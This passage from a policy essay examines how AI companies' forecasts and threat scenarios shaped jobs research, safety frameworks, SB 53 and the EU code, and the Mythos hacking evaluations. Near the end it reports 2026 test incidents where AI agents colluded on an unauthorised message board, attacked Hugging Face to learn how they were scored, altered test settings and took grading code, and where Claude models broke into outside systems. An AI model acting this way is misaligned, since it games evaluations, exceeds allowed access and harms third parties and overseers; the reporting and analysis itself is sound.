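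In July, lawmakers were advancing new bills to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively, without waiting for Congress. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule that closely matched one of Anthropic's requests. Data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil now need a licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users, and existing sites have 90 days to get one. According to Parekh, the Chinese developer Moonshot had already dropped a planned $150 million deal to use chips in Indonesia. A day after the rule was announced, NVIDIA said it would stop all sales to China.

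The match between the request and the rule is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the rule. Journalists had reported on the rented data centres before Anthropic's paper, which cites their work, and many officials already wanted stricter controls. Amodei had asked again in September for action on remote access, so even if Anthropic did persuade someone, the scenarios may not have been the reason.

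The rule does make part of the paper easier to test. Anthropic argued that China kept up by evading the controls, and several of the main routes around them are now closing. If those routes stay closed and Chinese models are still only a few months behind in 2028, Anthropic will have been wrong about what kept the American lead small. It could still blame poor enforcement, since it never said how much smuggling, renting or distillation would prevent the large lead.

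## AI companies' research and forecasts on jobs

AI has already begun to affect employment, and much of the best evidence is in AI developers' records of how people use their models. The developers decide which findings to release, so the main risk in this research on jobs is selective publication.

OpenAI's economists found that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. If ten people in an office each save 48 minutes, they save eight hours in total, or one person's working day. Their employer could use that time to get more done, or could manage with nine people. A company that publishes the minutes saved and nothing about staffing leaves out the possible job losses.

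### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, the magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, four unnamed sources told WIRED that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had quit over this. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and joined the AI evaluator METR.

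Cunningham wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was caught between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Landymore changed this to "propaganda arm", which is much stronger.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but should build solutions as well as publish research on problems. Because OpenAI was both a research institution and the leading company putting AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024.

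| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon wrote the memo | WIRED saw it | Documented |
| Cunningham called the team an advocacy arm | WIRED's sources described the message | Reported at second hand |
| OpenAI held back unwelcome findings | Unnamed sources | Alleged; OpenAI denies it |
| At least two people left over this | Unnamed sources | Alleged; only Cunningham is named |
| OpenAI increasingly published work that flatters its technology | An unnamed economist who had worked with OpenAI | Alleged |

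None of the three news accounts identifies a specific study that OpenAI suppressed, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem was. Friedlander's reply doesn't settle the question either, because a company can publish more research than before and still withhold results it dislikes.

Kwon's memo can be read generously to mean that a company that causes a problem should help fix it. But if researchers have to wait to publish until they can offer a solution, the worst findings will come out last, because those problems are the hardest to solve. Officials may have their own remedies and need only to know about the problem.

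Several journalists linked the dispute to Miles Brundage, who had resigned as OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for human-level AI in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that the publishing constraints had "become too much" for him. He also called some constraints reasonable in industry, and had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's rules. His signed account is stronger evidence of the constraints than anonymous complaints are, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used the constraints to hide bad news about jobs. Brundage said he was also leaving because people are right to question policy ideas from industry, given its financial conflicts of interest.

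The economic research team's reporting line may matter more than the memo. The team belonged to Brundage's group until 2024, then moved under Chatterji. According to Gizmodo's summary of WIRED's report, Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief who asked the White House for 100 gigawatts of new power a year. If so, the person responsible for persuading governments also oversees the economists whose findings governments might use against the company. This creates a conflict of interest even if Lehane never interferes, because the researchers can guess which results he would welcome.

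### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known forecast of job losses from AI. In May 2025, he told reporters that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025)), or between May 2026 and May 2030. He committed himself to little, because he said only that this "could" happen and gave no probability. He also didn't define an entry-level job or say whether he was subtracting the new jobs AI might create.

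In the same interview, Amodei made a second forecast that has had much less attention. Companies then mostly used AI to help people do their jobs. He expected them to increasingly use it to do the jobs outright, in "as little as a couple of years or less". This is a better forecast for Anthropic to make because it concerns something Anthropic can measure, but outsiders can score it only with data from Anthropic or its competitors.

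Six months later, two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, cited Amodei's unemployment warning, along with other forecasts, as the impetus for a bill on AI and jobs, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). In the press release, the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), Hawley says that "experts project" unemployment of up to 10–20% in the next five years. He doesn't name Amodei or mention that Amodei sells the technology. Ursula von der Leyen had left out the same information in her budget speech, where she said "we expect".

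The senators' bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, was nonetheless a sensible response to an uncertain forecast. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and the department would publish the results. The reporting would add some paperwork, but it would give the country an early warning if Amodei is right.

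The bill's weak point is that employers would have to say why they laid people off. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Sam Altman accused companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Altman has an obvious reason to want AI blamed for fewer layoffs, but he may still be right, because an employer looks more modern if it says it is automating than if it says it hired too many people.

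### Employment to late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). That month 6.9 million people were unemployed, compared with the roughly 17 million who would have been at a rate of 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range.

The drop in the unemployment rate to 4% makes the job market look better than it was. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Economists attribute the decline partly to ageing and lower immigration. Even if AI had driven out all one million people and they still wanted jobs, adding them back to both the unemployed and the labour force would give a rate of about 4.6%, less than half of Amodei's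 lower figure.

Some of the most useful evidence against an imminent jobs crisis came from Amodei's own company, Anthropic. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, its head of economics, published an essay on X that drew on 18 months of the company's research. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the analysis in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. McCrory compared unemployment in occupations where people use Claude to automate a large share of tasks with unemployment in less exposed occupations. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, unemployment should have risen more in the first group, but McCrory found that it had not.

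McCrory thought this was because AI's abilities are so uneven. Every occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue includes tasks that Claude does not handle, and complex work still needs people to direct the models and catch mistakes. He also predicted that AI would not make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now", a forecast that readers can check in July 2027.

McCrory's comparison is weakest on entry-level jobs, where Amodei's forecast is most specific. US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job belongs to neither of the groups he compares. If firms stopped hiring junior analysts but kept the ones they had, unemployment among analysts might hardly change. McCrory found that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had weakened over the past year, in line with earlier research at Stanford. This is far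 short of the loss of half of all entry-level jobs, but one would expect weaker hiring to be the first sign of such a loss.

Amodei's forecast did not come true by the earliest date in its range, but the range has more than three years left to run. Employers did not expect it to come true soon. In a survey of chief financial officers reported in March 2026, expected losses for the year were about 502,000 roles, or 0.4% of the total.

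Amodei has also changed his forecast. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May, at an event with the head of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, connects this with the Jevons paradox, a British economist's observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal because they made steam power cheaper.

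Some arithmetic shows how much this argument depends on demand:

workers needed = amount of work customers want ÷ amount each worker produces

If each lawyer produces ten times as much, the country needs as many lawyers as before only if clients want ten times as much legal work. If they want five times as much, half the lawyers lose their jobs. The optimistic forecast and the "half of all entry-level jobs" forecast can therefore start from the same view of what AI can do and differ only on how much more work customers will buy, which AI developers have no special knowledge of.

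Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei softened his tone either because he had seen new evidence or because alarming forecasts had become politically damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon. In June, however, Amodei argued that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. It is odd that he would harden his message again a month later if he had softened it for political reasons, so he may simply be unsure.

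### Playing harm down and playing it up

Some critics accuse OpenAI of playing down AI's effect on jobs, while others accuse Anthropic of exaggerating it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

AI companies have possible motives for both playing down and playing up job losses. A company that plays them down avoids frightening the public and gives politicians less reason to tax or restrict it. Landymore notes that OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1 trillion. A company that plays them up also advertises its product to employers and investors, since a product that could replace half of an employer's junior staff is worth a large part of those workers' wages. Anthropic's warning also makes the company look more responsible than its competitors.

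Each company has done some things that don't fit its supposed motive. In the interview that contained his forecast, Amodei suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model would go to the government, and said this was obviously against his economic interest. The tax would cost Anthropic a real but modest amount, far less than Axios implied when it wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars. To raise even one trillion a year at 3%, AI companies would need revenue of $33 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy. Anthropic also let McCrory publish findings that contradict its chief executive's most famous forecast. OpenAI published a long policy paper in April 2026 that warned of job losses.

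The motives are therefore little help in correcting the forecasts. An official who discounts Amodei's figures because he gains from alarm, and OpenAI's reassurances because it gains from calm, will settle somewhere in the middle for reasons unrelated to the labour market. Researchers have measured a consistent bias in drug studies, but nobody has done so for these forecasts.

### OpenAI's industrial policy paper

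OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists ideas for governments facing an economy transformed by superintelligence, by which OpenAI means AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI to help them. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI says the transition is already underway because leading systems have gone from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and it expects them to take on projects of several months if progress continues.

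The policies in OpenAI's paper let governments choose how to share the gains from AI and limit the harm, but they all assume that the technology is on its way. OpenAI does call the ideas exploratory and invites readers to challenge them. It also acknowledges that the gains could end up with "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

The remedies differ in how far they require a government to trust this forecast.

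| Remedy | When the public pays | OpenAI's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits that rise automatically when job losses pass a set level | Only if the losses happen | Small |
| Trials of a 32-hour week at full pay | During the trial, if the state offers incentives | Small |
| Higher taxes on capital gains, AI profits and automated labour | Companies and investors pay, and pay more if AI succeeds | Would cost it money |
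| A public wealth fund that invests in AI and other companies | When the state puts money in | Might contribute, but would gain an investor |
| Wide access to AI, including free or cheap services | Straight away, if the state subsidises it | More customers |
| Faster expansion of the power grid | Years before the demand is certain | More electricity |

The automatic benefits are the most attractive of these for a government that doubts OpenAI's forecast. Officials would set the trigger in advance, pay nothing if AI proved disappointing, and stop paying when conditions improved. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes the trigger as a measure of displacement caused by AI. To measure that, the government would have to either believe employers' explanations for job losses or use developers' data on who is automating what. A developer could then affect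 when payments start by choosing which data to release. Ordinary unemployment figures would be a cruder trigger, but AI companies could not influence them in this way.

The wealth fund would create a new conflict of interest for the government. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that the fund would tie social programmes to the AI industry's success. A state that paid its citizens from AI companies' profits would have a reason to regulate those companies less strictly. The fund could also give people who own no shares a part of the gains, as OpenAI says it would. The Next Web compares it to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a dividend from oil. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to decide together who would put in the money.

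Much of the criticism concerned OpenAI's conduct. Salvaggio points out that the company now proposes audits and incident reporting but opposed a 2024 California bill that contained both. He allows that it may have objected to the details, or to a single state making the rules. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, adds that OpenAI's paper leaves out antitrust enforcement and data privacy. OpenAI also wants data centres to "pay their own way" on energy but does not propose that they disclose how much they use. Nemitz, a former director at the European Commission, thinks OpenAI probably left out disclosure deliberately. These omissions are more informative than the lobbying record because they show which policies a reader would have to add to complete the list.

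Other readers viewed the paper more favorably. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has fought OpenAI over state laws, called it "a real improvement" on vaguer predecessors and liked its ideas on audits. He also noted that a political group whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had campaigned against a New York politician who sponsored an AI safety law. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, agreed with the paper's account of the problem but had heard most of its proposals in Senate meetings in 2023 and 2024. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, also quotes Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, who calls OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate. Velasco doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the paper, but she wants the discussion OpenAI started to include others.

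OpenAI's global affairs team wrote the paper. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI won't discuss job losses at all, but it fits Kwon's memo well because it presents the losses alongside solutions.

### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic founded an institute to study how powerful AI will affect society and to tell the public what it learns. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, runs it as Head of Public Benefit. The institute combines three existing teams, which test the limits of Anthropic's models, study how people use them, and track their effect on jobs and the economy. It is also developing work on forecasting AI progress and on AI and the legal system.

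Anthropic says that the institute has information that "only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", and promises to report it candidly. The institute is part of the company, and keeping that promise depends on the managers who made it. The founding announcement mentions no outside funder. It also doesn't mention a guaranteed right to publish after a fixed delay, an outside board to hear complaints, or any other protection for a researcher who wants to publish something Anthropic dislikes.

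The institute has some advantages over the arrangement WIRED described at OpenAI. Anthropic put its lobbying under a different person, Sarah Heck, the head of public policy. One of the first recruits, the economist Anton Korinek, is on leave from a professorship at the University of Virginia, and a researcher with another job to return to can more easily disagree with the company. Another early recruit, Zoë Hitzig, previously studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI.

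McCrory's essay is an encouraging early sign of independence, because Anthropic's economists contradicted their chief executive. It was not a severe test, though, because their news was reassuring and unlikely to drive away customers or bring in new regulation. Publishing evidence that a particular Claude product was putting people out of work would be a stronger sign.

When Anthropic announced the institute, it predicted "far more dramatic progress" within two years and said that extremely powerful AI would come much sooner than many people think. The institute's forecasters may well agree, and may have good evidence. But Anthropic published this prediction before they joined, and a forecaster who came to expect slow progress would undermine the stated reason for having the institute.

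### What outsiders can study

Anthropic publishes some of its records in the Anthropic Economic Index, which shows how people in different occupations use Claude. Amodei told Axios he hoped it would encourage other companies to do the same. Without the index, outsiders would know much less about which jobs are exposed to AI. But Anthropic decides what goes into it, and a researcher who wants to study a new question needs the underlying records or Anthropic's help.

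OpenAI announced a pilot programme of grants for outsiders alongside its industrial policy paper. It received more than 400 responses and in August 2026 chose 14 projects to share $1 million in cash and up to another $1 million in credits for using its models (OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026)). Each project gets an average of about $71,000 in cash for six months' work.

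Two of the projects could widen the range of futures that officials consider. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, think tanks from different sides of American politics, will write scenarios with low, moderate and high disruption to jobs, and link each to signs that officials can watch for and policies they could adopt. OpenAI's own paper has no low-disruption scenario. The Windfall Trust will set up groups in several countries to study taxes, welfare and employment under different scenarios.

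OpenAI asked the grantees to challenge its assumptions, and the think tanks have reputations to protect. But OpenAI chose the grantees, and in its announcement it doesn't say whether it can review their results before publication or offer them records of how people use ChatGPT. Researchers can use credits to run OpenAI's models and test whether one can draft a contract, but not to find out how many law firms have stopped hiring juniors because it does.

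## Company threat scenarios in AI safety law

Dario Amodei has warned of mass job losses, but his company, Anthropic, does not include them among the dangers in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy covers weapons, AI systems that sabotage human plans, and AI that takes over scientific research. Such policies, usually called safety frameworks, contain the threat scenarios that AI developers have chosen to prepare for. California and the European Union (EU) have since made these frameworks part of regulation, so a company's choice of which harms to prepare for can affect what governments watch for.

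### How a safety framework works

A framework starts from a feared harm, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help. The developer describes how capable a model would have to be to make this likely, tests its models against that threshold, and promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses it. A model reaches Anthropic's lowest weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model.

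The developer usually both writes the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. This is a conflict of interest, because crossing a threshold means extra work and can delay a product. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic explains the change and publishes a log of all its revisions, so readers can at least see what it altered.

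Developers can also withdraw their promises. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it split the policy into plans it will carry out whatever its competitors do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argued that if careful companies pause, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay where necessary if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on. Officials are safer treating a framework as a roadmap that its developer can revise.

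### Five lists of harms

OpenAI's list of threats is in its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The EU's list comes from its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission, July 2025) applies only to the most advanced models. California's list is in SB 53, enacted in September 2025. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

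| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control of a model | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a source of other risks | No |
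| Discrimination | No | No | No | An example to consider | No |
| Job loss | No | No | No | "Economic security" is an example to consider | No |
| Concentration of power | No | Partly | No | An example to consider | No |

The EU code and SB 53 cover different kinds of cyberattack. The EU code includes models that help people carry out large attacks. SB 53 counts an attack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", so an attack in which a criminal directed the model step by step would seem to fall outside that clause.

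Anthropic gave the most famous warning about AI and hacking, but its main policy has no hacking threshold. A separate document it wrote to comply with SB 53 does cover hacking. Officials who read only the better-known policy would misunderstand what the company assesses.

### Where the categories came from

The idea of a safety framework came from outside the AI developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces it to a proposal METR made in 2023. Anthropic published its first framework that September, and METR later counted twelve companies that had one.

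Governments were planning for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and for hacking, long before chatbots existed. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines and the need to keep them under control. The developers contributed mainly by selecting from these fears and turning each one into something they could test.

California then adopted the companies' format in SB 53, which requires every large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The law says that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". It prescribes no standards for their content, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Each developer therefore writes the thresholds that the state will judge it by.

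People outside the companies also influenced the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened an expert group, whose recommendations SB 53 follows. Three campaign groups sponsored SB 53. Anthropic supported it, while several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded changes.

GovAI says that company frameworks also served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act. This is more plausible for the EU's code of practice than for the Act itself. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, say that the Act's explanation of systemic risk comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima code of conduct, an agreement between governments. Caroli is well placed to know because she helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer.

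Governments seem to have influenced how companies treat manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but dropped it from the three main categories in 2025. Google DeepMind (2024) had left it out from the start. In July 2025 the EU code made "harmful manipulation" one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Google added it that September (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), and OpenAI later included it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators. Google may have planned the change anyway, but OpenAI clearly borrowed from regulators, because its definitions of hacking and weapons risks repeat the EU code's almost word for word.

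### What the lists leave out

Most of the listed harms involve a criminal misusing the product or a model that goes wrong. Job loss and concentration of power could result from products that work well and sell widely, and preventing them might mean selling less. Developers therefore have a motive to leave these two harms out of their threat scenarios.

Companies also have a respectable reason for leaving out some harms. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Discrimination is not new, and job losses would probably build up over years. These criteria make sense for deciding whether to hold back a model, but a government also has to prepare for harms that are slow, familiar or hard to measure.

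Anthropic partly covers concentration of power. It recommends that once AI can automate research, controls should be strong enough to stop malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive, from using the models to cause a catastrophe. SB 53 has no equivalent clause and excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

In March 2025, the third draft of the EU's code of practice moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act itself gives discrimination and privacy as examples of systemic risk. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues thought the drafting process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They reported that a workshop participant had said requirements needed to be reduced so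 that Europe would not miss out on innovation. This suggests a commercial motive, but not that a particular company requested the change.

Other organisations protested against leaving the assessment to businesses that build products on the models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes this arrangement as a long-standing lobbying aim of large technology companies. There is a case for the arrangement, because a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications can see whom it turns down. But the bank usually can't inspect the training data, where much of the bias originates. The final code includes discrimination as one of many examples that developers draw on when they look for further risks.

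California's lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause harm. They also let developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models instead of publishing those assessments.

The EU code also requires developers that sort a risk into tiers to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far, and to explain their assumptions. This gives regulators dated estimates from the people who know most about the next models. But the code allows developers to draw on forecasts they produce together, so similar dates from several developers could come from one source. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that it was "nobody's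 job" at the EU's AI Office to follow the latest developments and work out what they meant for the office.

### The Mythos Preview warning

Britain already had government testers when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic would not release the model to the public because of its hacking ability. Only selected partners could use it, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and the security company CrowdStrike (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners*, 2026). Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using the model (Carvão, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, 2026).

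Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had not originally trained the model for security work. If general progress in coding was enough to produce this ability, other developers would soon have it too, and criminals might exploit the flaws before anyone repaired them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison found it reasonable to restrict the model to security researchers.

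Shares in cybersecurity companies fell in March, before the announcement, when *Fortune* reported that Anthropic was testing the model. Britain's Business Secretary reportedly issued an emergency advisory urging company leaders to strengthen their defences (Tech Jacks Solutions, *UK Safety Institute Finds Claude Mythos Can Execute Autonomous Enterprise Cyber Attacks*). The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes in *That Mythos moment* that opinions about the model differed but governments thought they needed independent verification.

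This was hard to get because the best evidence for Anthropic's claim was a set of unfixed flaws that would have been dangerous to publish. Outsiders needed access to the model itself.

### What the British testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, received early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had run the same kinds of hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

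Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first model to take over an entire simulated company network, a 32-step task, which it completed in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. As Quinn emphasised on the news site Digit, AISI could not establish whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

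A month later, a newer version of Mythos took over the same network in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete a second simulation (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling in a year. In February, it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Both Mythos and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

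GPT-5.5's results support Anthropic's forecast that competitors would soon catch up. They also make Mythos look less exceptional than the April publicity suggested.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws and that about 150 more organisations would join. The count comes from Anthropic, but each partner can check the flaws in its own software.

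### The break-ins of July to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a test of hacking ability. METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*.

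Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. It described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

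These incidents confirm an important part of the April warning. Models from four developers broke into real systems, so the ability exists outside AISI's simulations and was not a marketing invention by Anthropic. The incidents only partly resolve AISI's question about well-defended targets. Hugging Face is a real company, but an attack by hundreds of agents is weak evidence of what one model could do alone.

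Anthropic's April scenario left out harm caused by developers. It described criminals with access to a powerful model, and its remedy was to choose customers carefully. That would not have prevented the break-ins, which happened while developers were testing their own models.

The frameworks had a similar gap. Google's requires safeguards against misuse of a model's hacking ability before outsiders can use the model, but not before "internal deployment or further development", though its safeguards against misaligned models cover high-risk internal use. Anthropic's policy addresses models that manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. The OpenAI agents that changed test settings came close to this behavior, but the four Anthropic cases did not fit the description well, because the models were carrying out assigned tasks and hid nothing.

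Hacking tests are dangerous partly because they have to be realistic. Under the EU code, developers should draw out a model's full abilities and give testers access to versions with the fewest safeguards, since a weaker test would underestimate the threat. But a developer that does this runs its most capable hacking model with few restraints, and the public then depends on the test environment to contain it. A threat scenario about outsiders can therefore lead a company to create the same danger in its own laboratory.

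SB 53 probably did not require developers to report most of these incidents. It requires them to report loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and if few people are hurt, a catastrophic risk must involve more than $1 billion in damage. Another clause, on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, might cover the secret message board. In Europe, some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts such tests as research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*.

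### Were the warnings marketing?

In *Mythos or mirage* (2026), Rhidian Jowers of Airbus Protect, which sells security services, urged readers to look past the marketing around Mythos. Anthropic had clearly benefited from the attention. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell helps advertise the company's other models, and the free credits introduced some of the world's largest software companies to Mythos. By mid-June, Anthropic was selling the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That could mean the danger had been exaggerated, or that the restriction was meant to give defenders a two-month head start.

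AISI's results and the later break-ins count against the idea that the warning was only marketing, though it may still have helped Anthropic raise money.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which seems to cover exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a prosecutor would have trouble using it against a forecast.

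SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the EU chapter's drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, so the accusation that such warnings shut out rivals is weak for small companies. Several of the large companies' trade groups also opposed SB 53, which they should have welcomed if the companies saw it as protection from competition.

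The accusation is more convincing when the competitors are companies that give their models away. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses the weapons threshold show that theft of the model would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. A company that lets anyone download its model could hardly show this. Requiring it would burden Anthropic less than it would some of its cheapest competitors. The requirement might still be justified, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

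Anthropic also asks for rules that would constrain its own business. In June 2026, it proposed a law requiring developers to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them (Anthropic, 2026).

Warnings have also hurt the companies that issued them. Fears of hacking led to the Commerce Department's June order, which took Anthropic's best models off the market. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, and it restricted its own use of the model, with little overall loss of computing power. These setbacks are imperfect evidence that the companies were sincere, because Anthropic could not have known in April what the Commerce Department would do in June.

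The lawsuits could do more to change what developers publish. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A detailed threat scenario could help a plaintiff prove that a company foresaw the harm, much as Milieudefensie could use Shell's scenarios against the company. SB 53 prevents large developers from responding by publishing nothing, but it doesn't say how specific their scenarios must be.

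## AI 2027 and other forecasts from outside the companies

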